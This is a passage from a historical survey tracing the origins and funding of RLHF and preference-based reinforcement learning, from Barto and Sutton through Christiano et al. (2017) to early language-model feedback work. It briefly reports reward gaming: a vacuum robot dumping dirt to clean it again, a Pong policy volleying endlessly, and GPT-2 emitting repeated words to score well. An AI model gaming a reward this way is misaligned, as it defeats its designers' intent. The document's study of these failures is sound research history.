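# Where AI alignment techniques came from: universities, companies, nonprofits and government funding

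## How the origin of a method can be traced

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or for checking whether it does. Some techniques change what a system learns, for instance by training it on people's judgments of its answers. Others examine the system without changing it, either by studying its internal workings or by attacking it to find where it fails.

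Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A neural network consists of many connected units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Engineers set the weights by training the network rather than by hand. They run examples through it, measure how far its output is from the output they wanted, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process many times. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude start as language models, which their developers train further to answer questions instead of just continuing a text.

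Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. At each step the system observes its situation, takes an action and receives some reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Problems usually come from the reward. In a standard textbook example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt dumps the dirt out so that it can clean it up again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats that example alongside a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt "had better be quite sure" that it is the purpose they really desire.

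### Four events that people call an origin

Wiener stated the problem decades before anyone had a working method for it, so a historian who starts with him will credit a different inventor than one who starts with the first working program. The "origin" of a method can mean at least four moments: when someone first states the idea, when someone makes it work (perhaps only on a toy problem), when someone applies it to systems as large as the leading ones of the day, or when most people who build such systems adopt it.

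Years can pass between these events. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, could be dated to 1998, 2000 or 2004. The method infers from observed behavior what reward the actor seems to be pursuing, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behavior. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell outlined the problem in an extended abstract in 1998, Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000, and Pieter Abbeel and Ng used it in a method for teaching robots by demonstration in 2004.

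The distinction between stating an idea and using it at scale matters most when people argue over credit. Universities and companies can both be said to have invented the same technique if universities stated the idea and companies used it at scale. A claim about origin is hard to test until the person making it specifies which event they mean.

### Funders, performers and sectors

A second confusion is between the funder, which pays for research, and the performer, whose staff carry it out. The two are often the same at a company but seldom at a university, where the professor works for the university but the money for students and equipment may come from a government agency, a foundation or a corporation.

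Research databases sort both funders and performers of research into sectors in a fairly standard way. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, used a database that labels an organization "education" if it can grant degrees, as universities do, and "company" if it is a private business that aims at profit. Nonprofits, government bodies and research facilities have separate labels. A nonprofit is a private organization that has no owners to receive its surplus, and a government laboratory is a research body that a state runs or controls. An independent researcher works for none of these organizations and lives on savings, a personal grant or another job. Databases of organizations have no natural category for such a person, so automated counts of who does AI research will tend to miss them.

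Organizations also change sector. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced* (2015), its first backers committed $1 billion in donations, and OpenAI (2018) was still welcoming new donors more than two years later. Today the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation exists alongside OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter). An OpenAI paper from 2017 therefore counts as nonprofit work, even though OpenAI's structure later changed.

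Researchers also move between sectors, so saying that a method "came from" a sector only identifies where someone worked when they wrote a particular paper. Paul Christiano, a central figure in training AI systems on human feedback, appears in a 2015 list of grant recipients of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI. He later worked at a US government center for AI standards, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his appointment to its board.

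### Following the citations

A citation genealogy is a line of descent between papers, based on what each paper credits to earlier ones. To build one, a researcher starts with the paper that presents a method in the form people now use, reads its discussion of earlier work, decides which of those works it actually drew on, and repeats the process for each of them.

It is hard to decide which cited works a method came from, because a reference list doesn't show why each work was cited. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, cites dozens of works. It cites Wiener and the philosopher Nick Bostrom to explain why the problem matters. It
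 cites the economics of employers and employees, where one party must design incentives for another, as a related problem, but takes no theorem from it. It also discusses a 2014 paper by Alan Fern and co-authors in which a machine helps a person whose goal it cannot see. Fern's group treated the person as part of the environment, whereas the later paper treats the person as someone who might choose to teach the machine. Other cited works were essential to the paper. Its proof that the problem is easier to solve than it looks uses a reduction that Ashutosh Nayyar and co-authors published in 2013, and its experiment runs a 2008 inverse reinforcement learning algorithm by Brian Ziebart and co-authors.

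Some papers state directly which earlier work their method follows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) lists ten works as a general "long line of work", then says "Our algorithm follows the same basic approach as" two earlier papers. The explicit sentence is much better evidence than the list because it identifies what was borrowed, so readers can compare the algorithms and check. It also gives up part of the paper's claim to novelty, whereas a long list gives up none and may be there to satisfy reviewers. The sentence still doesn't prove influence, since it describes a resemblance, and researchers sometimes discover their predecessors only when writing the related-work section. A remark that the new work "could also be seen" as an instance of an older framework is even weaker evidence, and this is how Christiano and colleagues describe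 their relation to the 2016 Berkeley paper.

Counting citations without reading them introduces other distortions. Färber and Tampakis found that AI papers with a company author collect significantly more citations than those without, although an earlier study they discuss, covering 2004 to 2016, had found no such gap. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which analyzed about 49,800 AI papers and their funders, found that industry-funded papers tend to cite recent literature and increasingly cite one another. A reader who follows references back from a company paper may therefore never reach the first statement of the idea, particularly if it came from an unfunded academic decades ago.

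Some researchers avoid citations for these reasons. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped 6,442 conference papers by co-authorship because they considered citations a noisy and imperfect signal of how ideas travel. Co-authorship data is cleaner, but it records who worked together rather than whose ideas they used. The 2016 Berkeley paper and the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues have no author in common, so a co-authorship map would not link them directly, even though the 2017 paper discusses the earlier work by name. Tracing ideas still requires reading the sentence around the citation. Even careful reading doesn't remove the bias of starting from methods that succeeded, since a search backward from them will rarely find similar ideas that led nowhere.

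### Following the money

A funding acknowledgment is a note in a paper, usually a sentence or two near the end, that names who paid for the work or supported its authors. It is often the only public link between a specific result and a grant. It seldom includes how much each funder gave or what each one paid for.

A paper's acknowledgments also omit some kinds of support. A company that pays its researchers' salaries has funded their paper, but the paper may contain no acknowledgment because there was no grant. The evidence is in the list of the authors' employers under the title. Donated computing is easy to miss too. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, was among OpenAI's first donors, and a gift to a whole organization may support many experiments without appearing in any one paper. A student fellowship may be acknowledged, but this is little evidence that the funder was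 interested in the topic, because a fellowship supports a person, who may then work on anything.

Affiliation lines can be incomplete when an author has ties to more than one organization. Abbeel, who co-wrote the 2016 paper with three others, listed only Berkeley, though he was already an adviser to OpenAI when it launched in December 2015. OpenAI's *Welcome Pieter and Shivon* later reported that he was taking leave from Berkeley to work at OpenAI full-time, and he had finished that sabbatical by February 2018. This does not suggest that OpenAI paid for the paper, but a reader relying on the affiliation line would wrongly take him for a purely academic author at the time.

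### One paper and its funders

The 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how complicated the funding behind a method can be. It treats a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the person knows. The robot therefore has to learn what the person wants while it helps, and the person gains by teaching the robot instead of simply doing the task well.

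An example with office supplies illustrates the second point. A person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she thinks only about her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth only 1.00. A robot that assumes her choice directly reflects her preferences concludes that she mostly wants staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, she would have lost 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot would have learned that she values both and made 50 of each, worth 50.

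In the experiment, an algorithm played the person and steered a robot around a grid. The robot then acted on what it had inferred about the reward. The experiment covered 500 randomly drawn reward functions. In the simpler version, the robot fell short of the best possible result by an average of 11.3 points after an expert demonstration and 0.2 after one designed to teach. In the harder version, the shortfalls were 16.1 and 4.3. The paper presents an idea with a small working demonstration. No human subjects took part, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether real people would teach this well.

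The paper's acknowledgments list support from a program of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, and a contract with DARPA's Defense Sciences Office. They also list the Berkeley DeepDrive center, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Life Institute and a fellowship from the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic science.

DARPA's SIMPLEX program had little to do with alignment. Its web page describes an effort to build mathematical tools for analyzing scientific data, with uses including materials science, neuroscience and autonomous systems. The last of these may explain the connection to robots. Clark (2016), in *Driver's Ed*, reported that Ford, Toyota, Volkswagen, Nvidia, Samsung, Qualcomm and Panasonic were each giving Berkeley's DeepDrive center $300,000, or $2.1 million in all, enough to support 20 to 30 graduate students a year.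 The companies wanted early access to self-driving technology. They could comment on proposals, but Berkeley chose the projects and could publish without restriction. Abbeel was one of the center's principal investigators.

The Future of Life Institute did set out to fund this kind of research. Its *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced about $7 million for 37 teams, most of which were to start by September 2015. One of the projects was Russell's, on AI systems that learn what people want by observing them. Even this project matches the paper only loosely, since its summary also stresses the limits on human and machine reasoning, which the paper barely covers. The institute was also distributing other people's money, most of it from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a program on risks from advanced AI, contributed $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals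 than the original budget could cover.

Open Philanthropy also funded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell leads. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* records a launch grant of $5,555,550 over five years. The Future of Life Institute was to support the center as well, according to TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016). The acknowledgment therefore names the center and one of its funders, the Future of Life Institute, but not Open Philanthropy, which funded both.

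The question of who funded it therefore has several defensible answers. The money originally came from American taxpayers, seven car and electronics companies, Musk and Open Philanthropy. Among the funders, only the Future of Life Institute and the center had set out to support work on aligning AI with human values. The acknowledgment lists no amounts, so the largest funder can't be identified from it. Open Philanthropy's page puts Russell's other support at roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, but those sums covered his and his students' research in general.

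Dates help a little in tracing which grants funded a method. The paper first appeared online in June 2016, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its launch grant on 29 August, so that grant probably paid for none of the original research, even though it is by far the largest of known size.

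## Learning a reward from human comparisons, 1977 to 2017

In the 2016 Berkeley paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot worked out the reward from a person's actions. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind laboratory used people's judgments instead. They showed a person two short clips of a system's behavior and asked which was better. They then trained a neural network to predict the answers and used its output as the reward. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers later applied to language models.

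University researchers had already built most of the parts of this method, largely with government money. The reinforcement learning came from a project that the US Air Force started funding in 1977, and the use of human judgments from work in Texas, France, Germany and Oregon, most of it published between 2009 and 2012.

### The Air Force project

A. H. Klopf, a senior scientist at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, proposed a theory of the brain in which the overriding goal of living things is to maximize certain variables related to pleasure. Physiologists commonly held that living things seek equilibrium, such as a steady body temperature, but Klopf argued that equilibrium is only a means to that goal. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research paid three professors at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to assess whether the theory had merit. The professors hired Andrew Barto as a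 postdoctoral researcher in 1977, and Richard Sutton joined soon afterward as a graduate student.

Barto recalls in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the Air Force office asked only for annual reports and a final report. He didn't answer to a teaching department and felt no pressure to publish.

Barto and Sutton rejected parts of Klopf's theory after examining it, but they kept its distinction between learning from errors and learning from rewards. Most machine learning worked by correcting errors. Each training example came with the right answer, and the learner measured how far above or below it its own answer was. A reward carries less information. Barto compares it to a film's score on a review website. The director can't learn from the score what the film should have been or how to improve it, and has to make different films and see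 how they score. But the person giving the reward only needs to judge how good the behavior was, without knowing what the right behavior would have been. Later work on human feedback depends on this, because people can often recognize good behavior that they can't perform or describe precisely.

The group's best-known early demonstration, in 1983, was a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Sutton's 1984 dissertation developed temporal-difference learning, in which a system corrects its forecast of future reward using the forecast it makes a moment later, so it can learn before the final outcome is known. Other researchers took little notice at first, and Barto's citations stayed low for years before rising steeply as the field grew. By the time he and Sutton published their textbook in 1998, the National Science Foundation (NSF) had also become a funder, on similarly loose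 terms.

NSF's own histories leave out the Air Force, which paid for the riskiest years of Barto and Sutton's research. NSF's *Reinforcement Learning* credits the agency's Energy, Power, Control, and Learning program with early support for the two researchers. Its *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* lists several other NSF programs that funded Barto. Both accounts may be accurate about NSF.

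The starting date of 1977 is debatable. Barto calls the work a rediscovery and points to Alan Turing's 1948 proposal for a machine that learns from pleasure and pain, and to Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned by playing against itself.

Few citations connect the 2017 paper to the earlier work in Massachusetts. Christiano and colleagues cite nothing by Barto, and they cite Sutton only as a co-author of a 2011 experiment in which people trained the controller of a prosthetic limb. Yet they trained their Atari players with an "actor-critic" algorithm, in which one component chooses actions while another estimates how well things are going. Barto, Sutton and a fellow student had used that design in 1983. By 2017 reinforcement learning was common knowledge, for which researchers seldom cite the original source. The link is easier to find in papers from a generation earlier that cite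 the textbook.

### A trainer with two keys

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin, described a method called TAMER. Ordinarily a programmer writes the reward into the task. Knox and Stone removed that reward and gave a human trainer two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval.

Other researchers had already let people reward software. Cobot, an agent in an online social world called LambdaMOO, treated users' feedback directly as its reward. A TAMER agent instead builds a model that predicts the trainer's feedback. At each step, it takes the action it predicts the trainer would approve of most. When the trainer presses a key to give feedback, the agent adjusts the model to bring its prediction closer to that feedback. When the trainer presses nothing, the agent leaves the model unchanged,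 since the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

TAMER is not quite reinforcement learning, because the agent considers only the immediate approval it predicts rather than the total reward it predicts over the future. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already thought about the long-term consequences before pressing the key, so the agent doesn't need to calculate them again.

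In fast tasks, it is hard to tell which action a person is judging. Knox and Stone used a standard test problem called Mountain Car, in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has taken several more actions by the time a person reacts. The agent therefore spread the credit or blame for each key press over the actions it had taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

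Nine people, after two practice runs each, trained agents to play the video game Tetris. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. The best program without a trainer in Knox and Stone's main comparison cleared about five at that stage. Another version of that program had reached about 42 by its third game, but its developers rejected it because it had lost the skill by the fifth and never recovered. The agents with human trainers stopped improving after the first few games, mostly because their trainers thought they could do no better and stopped giving feedback. Other programs cleared far more lines with more practice, and one reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games.

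The gain was smaller on Mountain Car, where nineteen people trained agents. Their agents beat a well-tuned conventional learner for about the first five attempts, after which the two performed similarly. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen, but the sample was small, so this is weak evidence that ordinary users could teach such a system.

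Knox and Stone acknowledge support from an NSF graduate fellowship and DARPA's Bootstrap Learning program. They said they wanted to let people without programming skills pass on what they know to machines, at a time when learning by trial and error was too slow and costly for uses such as driving.

### Rankings in place of scores

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so the same move earns less approval later. They had not tested this, but if it is true, it is a problem for any method that treats approval as a fixed scale. Asking which of two performances is better avoids at least some of this problem, because the person doesn't have to remember what a seven out of ten looked like an hour ago.

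Two groups presented learning methods based on such preferences at the same European conference in 2011. One group, at Université Paris-Sud in France, was thinking about swarms of small robots. An engineer can see whether a swarm is behaving well, but writing a reward for each robot is very hard, and nobody can demonstrate the behavior by hand.

A year later the same group published an improved version, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), in which the robot learns in a loop. The robot performs, and an expert decides whether the performance beats the best one so far. The robot then updates its estimate of what the expert likes and searches for a new behavior that should score higher. To make the estimate tractable, the program sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each performance by the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. It gives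 every cluster a weight, and the value of a performance is the weighted sum of these fractions. The expert's rankings constrain the weights, because every preferred performance must score higher than the one it beat.

The 2012 paper added a way to choose which performance to show the expert next. Many sets of weights fit the rankings collected so far, and a new candidate may beat the current best under some of them and lose under others. For each candidate, the program estimates the value of whichever performance would win, averaged over these sets of weights, and it shows the expert the candidate with the highest average. A candidate that might be excellent can therefore be worth showing even if it will probably lose. The exact calculation was intractable, so the group used an approximation.

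They tested the method on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which a program sets the monthly drug dose and has to balance tumor size against toxicity. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert demonstration, found the best dosing policy on its second attempt and solved Mountain Car after about seven. APRIL caught up after 15 attempts on both tasks, receiving one bit of feedback per attempt, either better or not better. The feedback came from a program that simulated the expert. In the cancer task, for example, it always preferred the lower total of tumor size and toxicity at the end of treatment. The result shows that a couple of dozen consistent answers can be enough, though real experts are less consistent.

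Symbrion, a European Union project, funded Riad Akrour, and the French national research agency paid for part of the work through a Franco-Japanese project.

The German group included Johannes Fürnkranz and Eyke Hüllermeier, and the German Science Foundation supported its research. The group objected to numerical rewards as such. Earlier researchers had used the same cancer problem with a reward of −60 for a patient's death, and the group considered any such number arbitrary. It ranked treatments instead, placing one that the patient survives above one in which the patient dies. If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if it does at least as well on both tumor size and toxicity. Otherwise the two are incomparable. The group's program learned from simulated comparisons of this kind to rank the possible doses in each situation. On 200 new simulated patients, its treatments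 led to a lower death rate than random dosing or any constant dose.

Learning without numerical rewards has a drawback, however. A natural approach is to prefer one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to another if it usually produces the better outcome. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, points out that this approach can produce a cycle. Suppose outcomes run from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and each of three policies produces three outcomes equally often. Policy A gets 2, 4 or 9, policy B gets 1, 6 or 8, and policy C gets 3, 5 or 7. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible pairings, so no policy is best. Fitting a single number to each outcome removes the cycle because the policies can then be compared by their averages. This is a good reason to turn people's comparisons into a reward.

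Fürnkranz's group at the Technical University of Darmstadt later did this in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016), which estimated a reward from pairwise comparisons and trained a system on it without needing a model of how its surroundings would respond. By 2017 Akrour had also moved to Darmstadt, where he and Fürnkranz worked with Wirth and colleagues on *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017). The French and German lines of research had merged, and most of the method was in place, before the OpenAI and DeepMind paper appeared.

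### Short clips and well-chosen questions

The French group had asked its simulated expert to rank whole performances. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli of Oregon State University thought short excerpts would be easier for people to judge. Their program generated two brief stretches of behavior from the same starting point, often only ten steps long, and asked which was closer to what the expert wanted. Alan Fern also co-wrote the 2014 paper on helping a person with a hidden goal that the Berkeley group discussed.

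Their method assumes that the expert has an ideal policy in mind and prefers whichever excerpt looks more like it, with occasional mistakes when the two excerpts are hard to tell apart. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of which policies the expert might have in mind, without learning a reward.

Wilson and his co-authors tried two ways of choosing questions. In one, the program draws two plausible policies and asks about a situation where they would behave differently. In the other, it generates a batch of possible questions and picks the one whose answer should change its probability estimates the most. The second method takes about ten times as much computation. On Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 500 random ones, because random questions tended to show two nearly identical excerpts of behavior.

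Carefully chosen questions also helped with balancing a pole on a cart, but they did only slightly better than random ones on a simulated gymnast and a simulated bicycle. The gymnast task needed just 25 random questions, which left little room for improvement. Here too, a program stood in for the expert and answered according to the same model of preferences that the learner assumed. This is about the most favorable test possible, so it doesn't establish that the method works with people.

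The Office of Naval Research, the US Navy's science funder, paid for the work with a grant. The Air Force and DARPA, two other American military funders, also funded precursors of RLHF. None of the acknowledgments in these papers mentions AI safety or alignment.

### How the 2017 method works

Christiano and colleagues trained two neural networks. One, the policy, controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari video game. The other, the reward model, took the policy's observation and action at each moment and produced a number. Three processes improved the two networks at the same time.

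In the first process, the policy practices. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.

Meanwhile, the system takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from the policy's recent behavior and sends them to a person. The person can choose the left or right clip, call it a tie, or say the two can't be compared, in which case the system discards the pair.

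The last process fits the reward model to all these answers, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip, and call the totals R₁ and R₂. The model's predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

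If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Equal totals give 50%. Only the difference matters, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%. This means the comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so the system rescales the rewards to a standard range before training on them. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

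People make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. The prediction in the example becomes 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%, and no prediction can go above 95%.

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. Under the basic formula, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the clip with the total of 2. If the person picks the other one, the penalty is 1.31, and the correction to the network is larger. A tie counts as half an answer for each clip. The 10% allowance matters most when the model is very confident. With totals 10 points apart, the penalty for an answer that contradicts the model's prediction would be 10 under the basic formula but only about 3 with the allowance, which limits how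 much one mistaken answer can distort the reward.

The system trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averages their outputs after putting them on a common scale. To choose questions, it draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and shows people the pairs on which the three models disagree most. This resembles Wilson's method of choosing questions by disagreement, but it is cruder, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

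All three processes run asynchronously, so the policy keeps training on the latest version of the reward while people compare new clips. People answer most often at the beginning and less often as training goes on.

### Results

The first tests used tasks that already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the system and used only to measure its performance. They also blacked out the score display in the Atari games and removed other clues to the reward, such as the signal that a game had ended. Most of the answers came from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm.

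"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) reported that, on eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. At three to five seconds each, 700 comparisons take one person between 35 minutes and an hour. With 1,400 answers from a program that always picked the clip with more true reward, the system did slightly better than when it trained on the true reward. The paper's explanation is that the learned reward also gives credit for behavior that usually comes before success, which makes it easier to learn from.

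Atari games were harder. The system received 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games and improved substantially on most of them. On the driving game Enduro, it beat the algorithm it was compared against because people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. On Qbert, it never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

These results are limited because each human-feedback curve shows a single run, and an author supplied the answers for two of the robotics tasks. The contractors had written instructions about what to prefer. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, they were to favor movement to the right and use height as a tiebreaker. The experiment therefore shows that people can use comparisons to teach a machine a known goal, but it provides much less evidence about goals that people can't put into words.

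In separate demonstrations, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, although nobody had a reward function for a backflip. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers gave all the feedback themselves, and the only measure of success was whether the videos looked right.

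The most important result for later work may be a failure in a test where the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, before the policy had learned anything, and did not update the reward model afterward. In the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of the goal, and the policy's behavior satisfied only that part. The vacuum robot had the same problem, but here the faulty reward was learned. With continued feedback, people can see the odd behavior and rank it lower.

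### What was new in 2017

Christiano and colleagues wrote that they follow the "same basic approach" as APRIL and a 2014 sequel from the same French group. They also wrote that their way of collecting judgments "closely follows Wilson et al. (2012)".

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) claimed scale as its contribution. Its reward model was a neural network that could work directly from the images on an Atari screen, whereas the French group led by Akrour had used a weighted sum of simple features. Earlier tasks involved a handful of moving parts or a small number of situations, while the new ones involved robots with dozens of joints and games that take thousands of hours of play to learn. The new clips could begin anywhere, but Wilson's excerpts always began from the same state, which requires a simulator that can reset to any point. Using short clips instead of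 whole performances let the researchers collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human effort. Human contractors made most of the comparisons, whereas the two 2012 papers had used programs.

Each of these changes improved the engineering of something that already existed, and together they turned a laboratory idea into a practical method. Universities stated the idea and made it work on small problems, and OpenAI and DeepMind first applied it to the leading systems of the day. Later papers still use the form they gave it. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents the alternation between training the policy and refitting the reward, together with the Bradley-Terry formula, as how such algorithms work. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a theoretical paper, builds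 its data from two stretches of behavior and one preference between them.

### What the companies supplied

Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor and cost about $25. Some 5,000 human comparisons took roughly five hours, or about $36 of labor at the US minimum wage. They noted that there was little left to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further, because labor and computing already cost about the same.

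The whole project cost more than $61. Testing five altered versions of the method on seven games, with three runs each, would take about 105 runs, or some $2,600 at the same rate, and there were many other experiments. The estimate also leaves out failed attempts and, above all, the salaries of six researchers, for which the paper gives no figures. Even so, an ordinary university grant could have covered the computing.

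The companies' main contribution was probably the time of people who already knew how to make large-scale reinforcement learning work. Shane Legg of DeepMind, one of the 2017 authors, had also co-written the 2015 *Nature* paper on neural networks that learn Atari games. OpenAI had built Gym, the toolkit used to run the experiments. This experience mattered because reinforcement learning algorithms are hard to get working, and a reward that keeps changing during training makes this harder. The companies also provided contractors, and the acknowledgments thank both organizations for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration". Some of the expertise came from outside the companies, since Berkeley's Pieter Abbeel had co-written the 2015 paper that introduced the algorithm behind the robotics results.

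They also had a different reason for the work. Knox and Stone wanted ordinary people to be able to teach machines, and the French group wanted to program robot swarms. Christiano and colleagues open with the worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that don't match human values, and they cite Bostrom and Russell on the danger. A method that works only on small problems does little to address that worry, so scaling it up was the point of the project. A university group could probably have taken the same step, and the Darmstadt researchers were already close with their 2016 paper.

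## Human feedback for language models and direct preference optimization

Language researchers turned to human feedback because it was easier to collect than their usual training data. A translation system normally learns from professional translations, which are expensive, but a bilingual user can rate a machine's translation in seconds.

Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, trained a translation system on this weaker signal at Heidelberg University, about two months before the OpenAI and DeepMind paper appeared. The system received a score for each translation it produced but was never given the correct one. A program supplied the scores in place of a user. When the system was adapted to a new subject area this way, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by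 up to 5.89 points.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (July 2017), Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber called translation a natural problem for "reinforcement learning from human feedback", which later became the method's name. They also simulated their raters, but made the ratings coarse, skewed and inconsistent, like those of real people.

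### Students, shoppers and news summaries

The Heidelberg researchers had less success with real ratings. They and an online retailer trained a system on 148,000 one-to-five-star ratings of translated product titles, got disappointing results, and suspected that the ratings were unreliable. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler therefore tested how reliable human raters were in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Sixteen university students scored 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others compared the same translations in pairs.

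The students who gave scores and those who made comparisons were about equally consistent, reaching 0.23 and 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adjusting for each student's harshness raised the figure for scores to 0.28. The researchers then fitted a reward model to each kind of feedback and used the model's output to train the translation system. Scores improved the system by 1.1 BLEU points and comparisons by 0.8. Professional translations of the same kind of material could have improved it by as much as 7 points.

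This result favors scores over comparisons, but OpenAI kept using comparisons. A study of thirty students can't settle which is better, though the difference has a plausible explanation. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had first asked OpenAI's labelers (the contractors who judge a model's output) for ratings from 1 to 10. The ratings drifted as the model improved, much as Knox and Stone had suspected in 2009. The Heidelberg students judged a fixed set of translations, so their standards had less reason to shift. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) objected that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the comparisons used for summarization. This objection is too strong, since OpenAI did publish agreement rates, which were poor at first.

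The German Research Foundation (DFG), which distributes public money to universities, paid for part of the 2018 Heidelberg study, and a Heidelberg internship program also supported it. DFG and a German-Israeli cooperation program funded the closest university counterpart to OpenAI's work on summaries.

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University in Israel wanted to replace ROUGE, a score that counts the word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. Most summarization systems trained by reinforcement learning used ROUGE as their reward. The group showed that more than half of the summaries ROUGE scored highly were not good according to human raters. They trained a reward model on 2,500 summaries that another team had already paid people to rate. The model's scores correlated at about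 0.5 with human judgments, compared with 0.3 for ROUGE.

The new reward also produced better summaries. Three people compared summaries of 20 news articles from two versions of the same system, one trained with each reward. The learned reward's summaries were preferred for 75% of the articles, and ROUGE's for 15%. The test was small, and the reward only trained the part of the system that selects sentences, while a separate network rephrased them. Böhm and colleagues also used Google's language model BERT without retraining it, partly because they had few ratings and partly because retraining it on long articles would have taken a lot of computing.

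The Darmstadt paper and the one by Ziegler and colleagues both appeared in September 2019. Ziegler and colleagues described the Darmstadt paper as concurrent work, and OpenAI described its next paper as following both.

### A reward and a leash

Ziegler and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to all of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters (adjustable weights). Labelers working through the company Scale AI picked the best of four possible continuations of a passage. The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that gave each text a single score. The researchers then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change a model, to train GPT-2 to write texts that scored well.

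A high score is easy to get by writing nonsense if the reward model has never seen that kind of nonsense. When the researchers trained a model only to sound positive, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" They prevented this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

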